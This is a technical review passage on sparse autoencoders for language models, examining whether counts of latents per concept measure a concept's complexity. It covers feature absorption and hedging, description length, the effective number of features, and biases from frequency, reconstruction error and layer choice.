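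The condition for two latents is fairly simple. Let $z_2$ be the second latent's activation, $m$ its average over all inputs, and $\theta$ the angle between the two directions. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

$$\frac{z_2 - m}{m}$$

takes on inputs where the first latent is *inactive*. This quantity is −1 whenever the second latent is inactive too.

If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, and the only value available is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent for dogs and a different latent that is active only on some of the same inputs. With absorption, "dog" is inactive on labradors, so "labrador" is sometimes active while "dog" is not, and the range extends from −1 to above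 zero. The merged direction from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's direction, and −0.71 is within that range, so the condition is met.

An optimal dictionary can keep some features as they are, including mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", and features that vary over their full range while the others are absent. Splitting turns a hierarchy into exclusive categories by giving each narrow case its own latent. Dorrell points out that absorption does the same, with the general latent covering all the cases that have no latent of their own.

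Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. The absence of nested pairs is surprising because language is full of nested categories, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. A single input on which "labrador" was clearly active without "dog" would extend the range above zero, so the pair would pass. The same SAE violated the condition on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so often that it was active everywhere a grammatical latent was. Whether latents are nested can therefore depend on the text an analyst uses for counting.

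Under Dorrell's objective, an SAE with unlimited latents keeps splitting features until every direction in which the data lie, measured from the decoder's offset, has its own latent. The theory of atomic features predicted instead that a large dictionary would have a latent for the parent and one for each child. The two results assume different objectives. The theory of atomic features assumes that the limit on active latents is high enough for every feature present, so the SAE gains nothing by activating fewer. In Dorrell's objective, every unit of activation adds to the penalty, so merging always helps. Whether feature counts can settle as dictionaries grow may therefore depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Top-K SAEs also limit the number of active latents, but they still show absorption in practice, perhaps because the limit is usually too low.

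### A boundary between children and parent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also derive a condition for absorption, but they use the word for the reverse of its usual meaning, in which specific latents absorb a general one. (They are not the group that studied joint activation.) In their version, the latents for apples, bananas and pears disappear, and a single latent for fruit represents all three fruits.

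In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is unique to the child, and $\alpha$ determines how much the children differ. Suppose $k$ children are present at once, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of $\lambda k$. Using only the family's latent costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the lost differences. The single latent is cheaper when

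$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the boundary is 1 for two children and 0.625 for five. There is no boundary when only one child is present, because the family's latent saves nothing. This limits how far the result applies to single words, since a token that means "apple" doesn't usually also mean "pear".

Raising the penalty past this boundary lowers the count for "fruit" from the number of its children to 1. In the usual form of absorption, stronger sparsity raises a general concept's count by adding exceptions. Stronger sparsity can therefore raise or lower a count, depending on whether the specific latents remain.

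The boundary matched an exact comparison of losses on artificial data to within about 5%, which mainly confirms the algebra. Trained Top-K SAEs are a better test, and they switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a latent for the parent as well as some for the children.

For a real model, the small language model Pythia-160m, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared how closely SAE directions matched the parent and the children in families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Families differed in the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on families held back for testing. Randomly regrouped words did not show this pattern. The researchers had replaced their preregistered measure after finding that family size dominated it, but they settled on the new one before the final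 test.

They also argue that hedging can't explain the result, because the latents' encoder and decoder directions are very similar. But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging changes both directions in the same way, so this similarity doesn't rule out hedging. The experiment supports a link between the theory and the overall geometry of word families, but it doesn't show how many latents any one family gets.

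### Dictionaries that keep general latents

SAE designers have tried to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. This is difficult because hedging and absorption change in opposite directions as the SAE gets wider.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What training gains | Better reconstruction | Fewer or weaker activations |
| Features affected | Any correlated features | A parent and its children |
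| The child feature | Has no latent of its own | Has its own latent |
| The parent latent's response to the child | Too strong | Too weak or absent |
| Gets worse in | Narrower dictionaries | Wider dictionaries |

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries inside one another. The first 128 latents might form the smallest, the first 512 the next, and so on up to the full width. Each has to reconstruct the input by itself, and training minimizes the sum of their losses:

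$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right).$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and $\beta_m$ is a weight, which is 1 in the standard version. A dictionary of 128 latents is too small to have a latent for the word "short". If its latent for "starts with S" were inactive on that word, the reconstruction from those 128 latents would be worse, so training favors keeping the general latent active.

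But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest adjusting the weights until hedging and absorption cancel out. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. A higher weight led to hedging and a lower one to absorption. For Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better on most tests than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature. This design gives an analyst one more setting that affects counts, and its best value differs between concepts.

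*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns most latents a parent and lets each of them be active only when its parent is. This rules out absorption between a latent and its assigned parent. Training moves inactive latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than Top-K SAEs. But Tree SAEs had more latents that were never active.

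Some absorption probably remains because each latent has only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If its latent sits under "adjective", it can still absorb the "starts with S" feature. The tree also raises the count for a specific concept if the analyst includes every latent active on all its examples, because a latent on the third level can be active only together with its two ancestors. The researcher chooses the number of levels, and Cao and colleagues tried two and four.

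They also show that latents can look nested without being related. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another, for "Republican" and "Democrat", was active only when the time latent was, but the time latent's activation on those words was weak and apparently accidental. Grouping latents into hierarchies by co-activation alone before counting them would place the political party latent under the time latent.

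Weak activations also complicate the claim that Matryoshka SAEs solve absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes "hard" absorption, which concerns whether a latent is active at all, from a "soft" form. It finds that Matryoshka SAEs reduce hard absorption but remain prone to soft absorption, and suggests that fixing both may require less sparse SAEs.

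Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues saw a similar effect, which they called partial absorption, in their toy model. When the parent feature varied in strength, its latent stayed slightly active on child inputs to correct for the fixed proportions in which the child's latent combined the two features. With both features at a strength of 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's only 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent became inactive. Counting active latents would therefore give 2 for the first input and 1 for the second, although both features were present in each.

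## Replacing the count with bits or an effective number

A feature count gives every latent the same weight, regardless of the dictionary's size or how often the latent is active. Two measures account for these differences. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to transmit something under a stated code. The *effective number of features* depends on how total activation is divided among latents, so rarely used latents add little to it. Researchers developed both measures for whole dictionaries or whole network layers, and applying them to a single concept requires further choices.

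### The cost of naming a latent

A count of one active latent represents more bits in a larger dictionary. If a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of latents, the sender can identify the active one by its number. That number takes 14 bits with 16,384 ($2^{14}$) latents and 17 bits with 131,072 ($2^{17}$).

Now suppose a concept has one latent in the smaller dictionary and eight in the larger one. Its length in bits depends on what the sender has to transmit:

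| Message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The concept's one latent in the smaller dictionary | 14 |
| All eight latents in the larger dictionary, in any order | about 121 |
| The one latent among the eight that is active on a given input | 17 |
| The family, if the code stores the eight latents as a family | 14 |

Listing eight numbers of 17 bits each would take 136 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 15. If the code arranges all the latents in families of eight, there are 16,384 families, so naming one takes 14 bits again. Saying which member is active takes 3 more, for the same total of 17. (Block-sparse codes save bits in a similar way.)

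Splitting the concept therefore adds 107 bits, 3 bits or none. The 121-bit message comes closest to defining the concept, since it identifies every latent that belongs to it, but splitting inflates it slightly more than it inflates the count. The 17-bit message is much less sensitive to splitting, but it reports only one occurrence of the concept, and a concept with a long definition can take few bits to report.

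These codes give all latents names of the same length. A code that gives shorter names to the latents that are active most often uses fewer bits on average. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard result. Short names are scarce because no name may be the beginning of another, or the receiver couldn't tell where a name ends. A 1-bit name therefore rules out half of all longer names, and a 2-bit name rules out a quarter. The best length for an item with probability $P$ is $-\log_2 P$, rounded up to a whole number of bits.

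A latent that accounts for one in 1,000 uses then has a 10-bit name, however many other latents there are. Adding thousands of latents that are hardly ever active changes almost nothing. But the length of the name now measures how rare the latent is. A latent for an unusual misspelling would have a longer name than one for legal language, though nobody would call the misspelling the more complex concept.

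### An SAE as a two-part code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, introduced description length as a way to choose between SAEs. They treat an SAE as a method for sending a model's activation vectors to someone else. For every vector, the sender transmits the latents' activation values $z$. The sender also transmits the decoder once, so that the receiver can turn those values back into approximate vectors. The total is

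$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}.$$

The first part grows with the number of vectors and the second doesn't, so with enough data the second part hardly matters. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each activation value takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A published SAE for GPT-2 has about 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. At 7 bits per value, describing a token with these latents takes 1,405 bits, while sending the 768 numbers of the original vector takes 5,376. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary. That figure is 7 times the 1,999 bits needed to name the latent, but their formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description,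 though by a smaller margin. The comparison also favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

The extreme case also shows when it is unsafe to ignore the decoder's size. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. If it has a billion vectors and the SAE has one latent for each, naming a latent takes just 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405. But the decoder contains a billion directions of 5,376 bits each, so the sender saves nothing. The ordinary SAE's decoder, spread over a billion tokens, adds only about 0.13 bits per token.

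Description length grows much less with dictionary size than a count does. In the "monster" dictionaries that Skierś and colleagues trained, specifying which 32 of the latents in use are active on an input takes about 219 bits in the smallest dictionary and 304 in the largest. The number of latents in use grew sixfold, while the number of bits grew by less than 40%. Neither leveled off, and each doubling of the dictionary added about 17 bits.

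### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

The formula involves a trade-off, because an SAE with fewer active latents usually needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this trade-off to choose the width. They fix an acceptable error, train SAEs with many combinations of width and L0 that meet it, and round the activation values as coarsely as the error allows. They calculate each SAE's description length from how often its latents take each value, and select the SAE with the shortest.

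In a test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments and dots, and most of their bits encoded activation values. Very wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits, and most of their bits identified which latents were active. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

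*Features as the simplest factorization*, a 2023 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, had already made a similar proposal, to minimize the combined information in the latents' values and the dictionary. On artificial data, that total dipped when the dictionary size matched the correct number of features. The dip on MNIST is encouraging because the data are real, but there is no correct answer to compare it with, only the impression that strokes are sensible parts of digits.

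With this procedure, someone counting latents chooses an acceptable error instead of a width. That is progress if the error can be justified independently, for example as the point at which the studied model's predictions start to get worse. But the selected width is the best for the dictionary as a whole, and it may be too wide for one concept and too narrow for another.

### When a split makes the description shorter

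Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide whether an SAE should split a feature. Suppose A and B are features that are simply present or absent, each on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each. Or it can have three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, but it doesn't always have the shorter description:

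| A and B occur together on | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.954 bits, L0 = 0.19 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.859 bits, L0 = 0.15 |

Below about 2.5%, a latent for the combination adds more bits than it saves. Minimizing description length therefore avoids some splits that would reduce a sparsity penalty, and the count for A would be 1 instead of 2.

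Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description can still favor one that gives misleading counts, as it does for the colors and shapes from the section on dictionary size. With six separate latents, each is active on a third of the objects, and sending all their states takes 5.51 bits per object. With nine combined latents, each is active on a ninth of the objects, and sending all their states takes 4.53 bits. The combined dictionary has the shorter description, even though color and shape are independent and it makes "blue" look more complex than "blue square".

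This happens because the code encodes each latent separately. After the receiver learns that an object is blue, the code still uses bits to specify that it isn't red or green. A code that assumes each object has exactly one color and one shape takes 3.17 bits with either dictionary. The dictionary with six separate latents is then preferable because its decoder is smaller.

Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the bits latent by latent because they want people to be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active, a property they call *independent additivity*. A more flexible code could be shorter but might be impossible to read. They do allow trees of latents like those in *Tree SAE*.

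Their example is "animal" and "bird". Suppose 40% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and one for all other animals, which takes 1.44 bits per input. A tree first encodes whether there is an animal, and encodes whether it is a bird only if there is one. This takes 1.37 bits, and a tree never needs more bits than the ordinary SAE. But its L0 is 0.6 instead of 0.4, because both latents are active on birds. Here the shorter description keeps the general latent that absorption would damage, but raises the count for "bird" from 1 to 2.

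### Short descriptions that mix concepts

Several later papers build on this work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an SAE's explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe the latents. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to a network's weights, which it divides into components that the network uses only some of the time. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for using a dictionary entry at all, on top of the penalty for each use. The added penalty depends on the entry's largest value in the data, not on how often the entry occurs. An objective like this should discourage splitting, because replacing one broad entry with eight narrow ones would incur eight of these penalties instead of one.

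A more basic problem is that the dictionary that gives the shortest description for a given error may not have one latent per concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show this in a toy model where concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either present or absent. They measure description length by the number of active latents instead of bits. Activating a latent for one concept when that concept is present lowers the squared error by 1. Activating a latent for two concepts when both are present lowers it by 2, and still adds only one active latent to the description.

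In the smallest case, an SAE has two latents for three concepts and can activate both latents at once. Suppose it has latents for "fork" and "lamp" but none for "knife". Changing the "fork" latent into one for "fork plus knife" lowers the error whenever forks occur with knives more often than without them. A short description can therefore assign one latent to two concepts, and an analyst who counted the latents for either concept would get 1.

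Mencattini and colleagues emphasize that the condition concerns how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. Two very common concepts will often occur together by chance, so mixing them can be worthwhile even if they are independent. In *Feature Hedging*, by contrast, the latent did not mix independent features, perhaps because those SAEs had a decoder offset, which the toy model sets to zero.

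They also prove that requiring purer latents can never lower the error or the number of active latents (L0). They use this to check nine standard SAE scores on real SAEs for Gemma, expecting an SAE with both lower error and lower L0 than another to mix concepts more. None of the nine scores clearly followed this pattern, and a score based on a language model's descriptions of latents ranked 89% of pairs of Top-K SAEs the opposite way. This may be only weak evidence against the scores, because the theorem is about the best possible SAEs, and a real SAE can have higher error and L0 just because it trained badly. Still, it leaves no established way to tell whether a short description comes from good latents or from mixed ones.

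### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that looks more like a count. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent $i$ a share $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

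If eight latents have equal shares, $F$ is 8. If one latent has nearly all the activation, $F$ is close to 1. $F$ is closely related to description length, because $\log_2 F$ is the average number of bits needed to name a latent under a code fitted to the shares. Splitting one latent evenly into eight raises $F$ from 1 to 8 and adds the same 3 bits as in the example of the two dictionaries.

To measure superposition in a network layer, Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons, so a value of 2 means the layer represents twice as many effective features as it has neurons. They argue that activation is a sensible basis for the shares because the usual sparsity penalty limits total activation, so training keeps a latent active only if it improves the reconstruction.

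Their first test used 100 toy networks that each represent 20 features with 5 neurons. The features were rare in some networks and common in others. They calculated a reference value of the measure from each network's weights, where the overlap between features is visible. They then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the networks' activations and estimated the measure from those alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values, so they captured the differences between networks well, though the values themselves could still differ.

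They next varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents on a small network with 64 neurons. The network had learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, $F$ kept growing across all the sizes they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

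This improves on the raw counts for "monster", but the plateau depends on a strong enough penalty, and the main evidence that the penalty is strong enough is the plateau itself. A penalty that suppresses some real features could also produce a plateau. In the theory of atomic features, a stable count also depends on the right sparsity, but the risk there was allowing too few active latents rather than setting too weak a penalty.

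On a real language model, $F$ is much lower than the count. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions. In one early layer, 21,000 latents were active at least once over 20,000 text samples, but $F$ was only 5,600, because a small share of the latents accounted for much of the activation. (They also give a figure of 10,000 for the same layer, without explaining the difference.)

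### Does the effective number track complexity?

The best evidence that $F$ can be meaningful as an absolute number comes from simple programs. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that converts a human-written program into transformer weights, to build one network that reverses a sequence and another that sorts a sequence. The reversing network uses 45 dimensions. $F$ was 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in the Tracr networks and in networks that learned the tasks from examples. When they compressed the networks to fewer than $F$ dimensions, performance declined and then collapsed.

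They also tracked $F$ during *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. $F$ fell sharply when the network began to generalize, as one would expect if it had replaced many stored answers with one compact rule. Over the training run, $F$ had a correlation of 0.908 with the *local learning coefficient*, a separate measure of a network's complexity estimated from how its error changes when its weights are disturbed.

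*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects that coefficient to description length. In the Pythia models, estimates based on it correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed. The two results together suggest that $F$ may be related to how many bits a network's solution takes. But the grokking result comes from 100 saved states of a single training run. Neighboring states resemble one another, so the correlation is weaker evidence than one from 100 separately trained networks.

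Other experiments show that $F$ depends on how a network is trained as well as on the task. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered $F$ by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons as a safeguard, which leaves room for fewer features. They also trained image classifiers on images altered to fool the classifiers. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, so this training should have lowered $F$. Instead, $F$ as much as doubled with two classes of image and fell by up to 60% with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them.

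Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal number of features. They warn that $F$ can mislead because SAEs can split or merge features, or produce latents that play no part in the model's computation. They add that the formula treats latents as independent, and that a latent's activation may not reflect its importance to the model.

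### The effective number for one concept

To score a single concept, an analyst could calculate the shares over that concept's latents alone. $F$ is one of the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the effective number of species in an area. The plain count is also a Hill number, but it ignores the sizes of the shares. Another Hill number, the inverse of the sum of squared shares, discounts small shares even more than $F$ does.

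| Shares of the concept's latents | Plain count | $F$ | Inverse of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Eight of 0.125 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One of 0.8 and 200 of 0.001 | 201 | 4.76 | 1.56 |

$F$ discounts rare latents, which is useful in the top row if the nine small latents are noise or stray matches. But it doesn't undo splitting. If an SAE splits a concept evenly into eight latents, every measure in the family gives 8.

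Splitting a latent matters less for a layer's score than for a concept's. If a latent with a thousandth of a layer's activation splits evenly into eight, an $F$ of 5,600 rises by about 12. The same split raises the score of the concept that the latent represented from 1 to 8.

The bottom row of the table is the earlier "starts with S" example of absorption. Its $F$ of 4.76, which lies between 1 and 201, was calculated by assuming that all the latents are equally strong when active. The latent that absorbed "short" in Gemma 2 2B had about five times the activation of the main latent. If all 200 absorbing latents were like that, $F$ would be 38. Much of that extra activation would represent the individual words, and the shares don't separate it from the part that represents the letter.

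Bereska and colleagues suggest handling splitting by counting latents that always occur together as one. They propose combining this with Matryoshka SAEs to see which latents stay linked at every level of detail and which separate. This would help when several latents represent one feature at the same time. But the pieces of a split concept are usually active on different inputs, like the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, so they would still be counted separately. Merging latents that have similar directions and are never active together might catch those pieces, but it might also merge "cat" and "dog".

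## Comparing two concepts within one dictionary

Suppose an analyst fixes the SAE and the counting rule, including the probe's cut-off, and finds 3 latents for concept A and 12 for concept B. Both counts now come from the same dictionary size and the same L0, so it is natural to conclude that B is more complex for the model. But B might only be more common in the SAE's training text, or the SAE might have failed to reconstruct most of what the model represents about A. The model might also represent B more strongly, or the SAE might read a layer at which the model has already combined the parts of A but not those of B. (Absorption is a further possibility, since it affects general concepts more than specific ones.)

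### How common each concept is

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets a latent. They used chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase ending in its name, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model describe what each latent responds to. They counted the concept as covered if a human rater judged one of the descriptions to be specifically about it.

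Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of latents that ever activate. The values of $n$ were about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million. A concept that appears once in 8 million tokens would probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. One that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such latents. A model can have a concept that the dictionary lacks. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary.

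How common a concept is can raise or lower its latent count. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. A rare concept may have no latent of its own, so a rule that counts only dedicated latents returns 0, but a probe may still identify the concept from several broader latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. So concept B's 12 latents could be narrow latents for a very common concept or broad latents that together identify a rare one. An analyst can distinguish these cases by checking what else activates the latents, but neither case shows that B is complex.

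Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE or the model was responsible, because the SAEs' training data was very similar to Claude's. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues suggests that the SAE is responsible, since it defines a feature's frequency by the SAE's training inputs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its SAEs trained on text from one subject area captured more of that area's rare concepts than those trained on general text. Changing an SAE's training text can therefore change which concepts have latents.

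A concept's feature count can have little to do with its complexity. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on photographs of birds had no latent for purple underparts, although a color on a body part is a simple concept by most standards. The paper attributes the missing latent to rarity, since very few of the birds have purple underparts.

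### What the SAE leaves out

A feature count includes only what the SAE reconstructs. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% may have been missing from the latents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the unexplained variance in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how much of the error, $x - \hat{x}$, a linear map could predict from the activation vector $x$.

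A linear map should predict the SAE's error well if the SAE merely lacks latents for some features. For example, if a missing feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the resulting error is the part of $x$ along that direction, which a linear map can calculate exactly. Engels and colleagues predicted about half of the error vector this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

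Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn than the linear part does. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the variance as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. A better method of choosing the active latents lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The model uses both parts, since adding either one back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

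The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of its variation from token to token, and large and small SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. The error is therefore systematic and affects some concepts more than others. If the SAE reconstructs examples of concept A badly and examples of concept B well, A's count of 3 may leave out much of what the model represents about A, while B's count of 12 may be nearly complete. The comparison is safer if B, which has the higher count, also has the larger error.

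Measuring the error on each concept's examples is a useful check, but the error may come from something else in the same text. Comparing a probe on the latents with a probe on the raw activations is more specific. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports this comparison for FlatASCEND, a small model that predicts events in patients' health records. On one set of intensive-care records, a probe on the raw activations from the first 48 hours predicted death with an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.836 for a probe on the latents. Even a probe that used only which events were in the record, without the model, reached 0.864.

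The loss can differ greatly between concepts in the same dictionary. On full records from a second dataset, the latents predicted death better than the raw activations did, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.811. (Events near the end of a record that reveal the outcome raise both figures.) But the latents explained only 13% of the variance in length of stay, while the raw activations explained 67%. A count of the latents for "long stay" would therefore miss most of what the model represents about it. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that a Top-K SAE keeps large activations, which represent distinct events, and discards the many small ones that represent amounts. But allowing 128 active latents instead of 16 made the predictions of length of stay worse, so the limit on active latents may not be the whole explanation, unless the larger set led the regression to overfit.

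Explained variance doesn't guarantee that the latents in a count correspond to features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 3,200 known features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A Top-K SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

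### How strongly the model represents each concept

Some concepts also have much less effect on the activations than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute both an easy feature and a hard one. Each input was a list of ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1. The networks had a separate output for each feature and learned to compute both correctly on new data. The two features therefore had the same role once computed, and differed only in how hard they were to compute.

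The easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, compared with about 5% for the hard feature (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). Part of the gap arose because networks learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature first. Networks can also compute hard features in several ways, which spreads the variance of those features over more directions.

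Frequency had a similar effect. A feature present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. The model itself may represent rare features more weakly, so training an SAE on balanced data may not remove the effect of frequency on counts.

Lampinen and colleagues warned that because SAEs minimize squared error, they may neglect weakly represented features that still matter to the model's computation. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, common features get more latents, and cutting a feature's variance to a tenth has the same effect on its allocation as making it a tenth as common. An easy concept could therefore have a higher count than a hard one because the model represents it more strongly.

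Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks represented harder features more sparsely. They trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the 64 units in the last hidden layer, and measured how evenly it used those units. The classifier concentrated on fewer units for harder features, even when the network had learned the hard feature first. A k-sparse probe might therefore need fewer of these units for a harder feature, which would give the more complex feature a lower count. Smaller changes to the activations were also enough to reverse the network's answer on the hard feature, so an intervention count at a fixed strength might be misleading too.

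These results concern a network's own units, and SAE latents may behave differently. Four binary inputs have eight combinations in which an odd number are 1. If the network represents each combination separately, an SAE might learn a latent for each, so the hard feature would have a count of 8 and the easy one a count of 1. If the hard feature is too weak for the SAE to represent, its count would be 0.

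The bias towards easy features also has exceptions, so no fixed correction would work. One type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. When Lampinen and colleagues combined dropout with certain training algorithms, the small networks slightly favored the hard feature.

### What a latent stands for at each layer

An SAE reads one layer of a model, and what a single latent represents changes with depth. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 latents at ten points in FlatASCEND, whose tokens stand for medical events such as a test result or a dose of a drug. For one dataset, they compared the latents at the model's input (layer 0) with those at layer 6:

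| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of token types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents active on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Latents active on only one category of event | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variance the SAE explains | 100% | 85% |

In the intensive-care data, one layer-6 latent responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. "Sedation" might therefore take three latents at layer 0 but only one at layer 6. "Benzodiazepine" might instead take one latent at layer 0 but several at layer 6, each combining it with other drugs or test results. Which concept looks more complex could then depend on the layer, just as it depended on the dictionary for "blue" and "blue square".

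Comparing both concepts at one layer doesn't solve this, because the model may combine the parts of one concept at an earlier layer than those of the other. Suppose it has combined the parts of concept A by layer 6 but combines those of concept B only at layer 8. At layer 6, A might have a count of 1, while B's count would be the number of its parts. At layer 9, both might have a count of 1.

The average of 30 token types per latent is also hard to interpret. At the input, the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens, so a latent can do little more than detect particular tokens. At layer 6, a latent might represent a fact about the patient and stay active on whatever events come next. It would then be active on many token types even if the fact were simple. Sainsbury and colleagues describe the change as a tenfold increase in complexity, but part of it may come from latents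 staying active in this way. Most layer-6 latents were not arbitrary mixtures, since 92% had more than half of their activations in a single category, such as laboratory tests or medications.

### Checking counts against another measure

Testing whether counts track complexity requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the number of latents. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) designed the SAEs in *AdaptiveK* to activate more latents on complex texts than on simple ones, so the difference in counts doesn't provide such a test. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, based on vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas and similar criteria. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a model's activations. A formula converts the predicted rating into the number of latents that the SAE may activate, from 20 to 320.

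Yao and colleagues' formula therefore largely accounts for the nearly linear relationship they report between a text's complexity and its number of active latents. AdaptiveK also reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with a similar L0. This result is more informative because it suggests that complex texts benefit more from extra latents than simple ones do, but it concerns the number of latents active on a text, not the number that belong to a concept.

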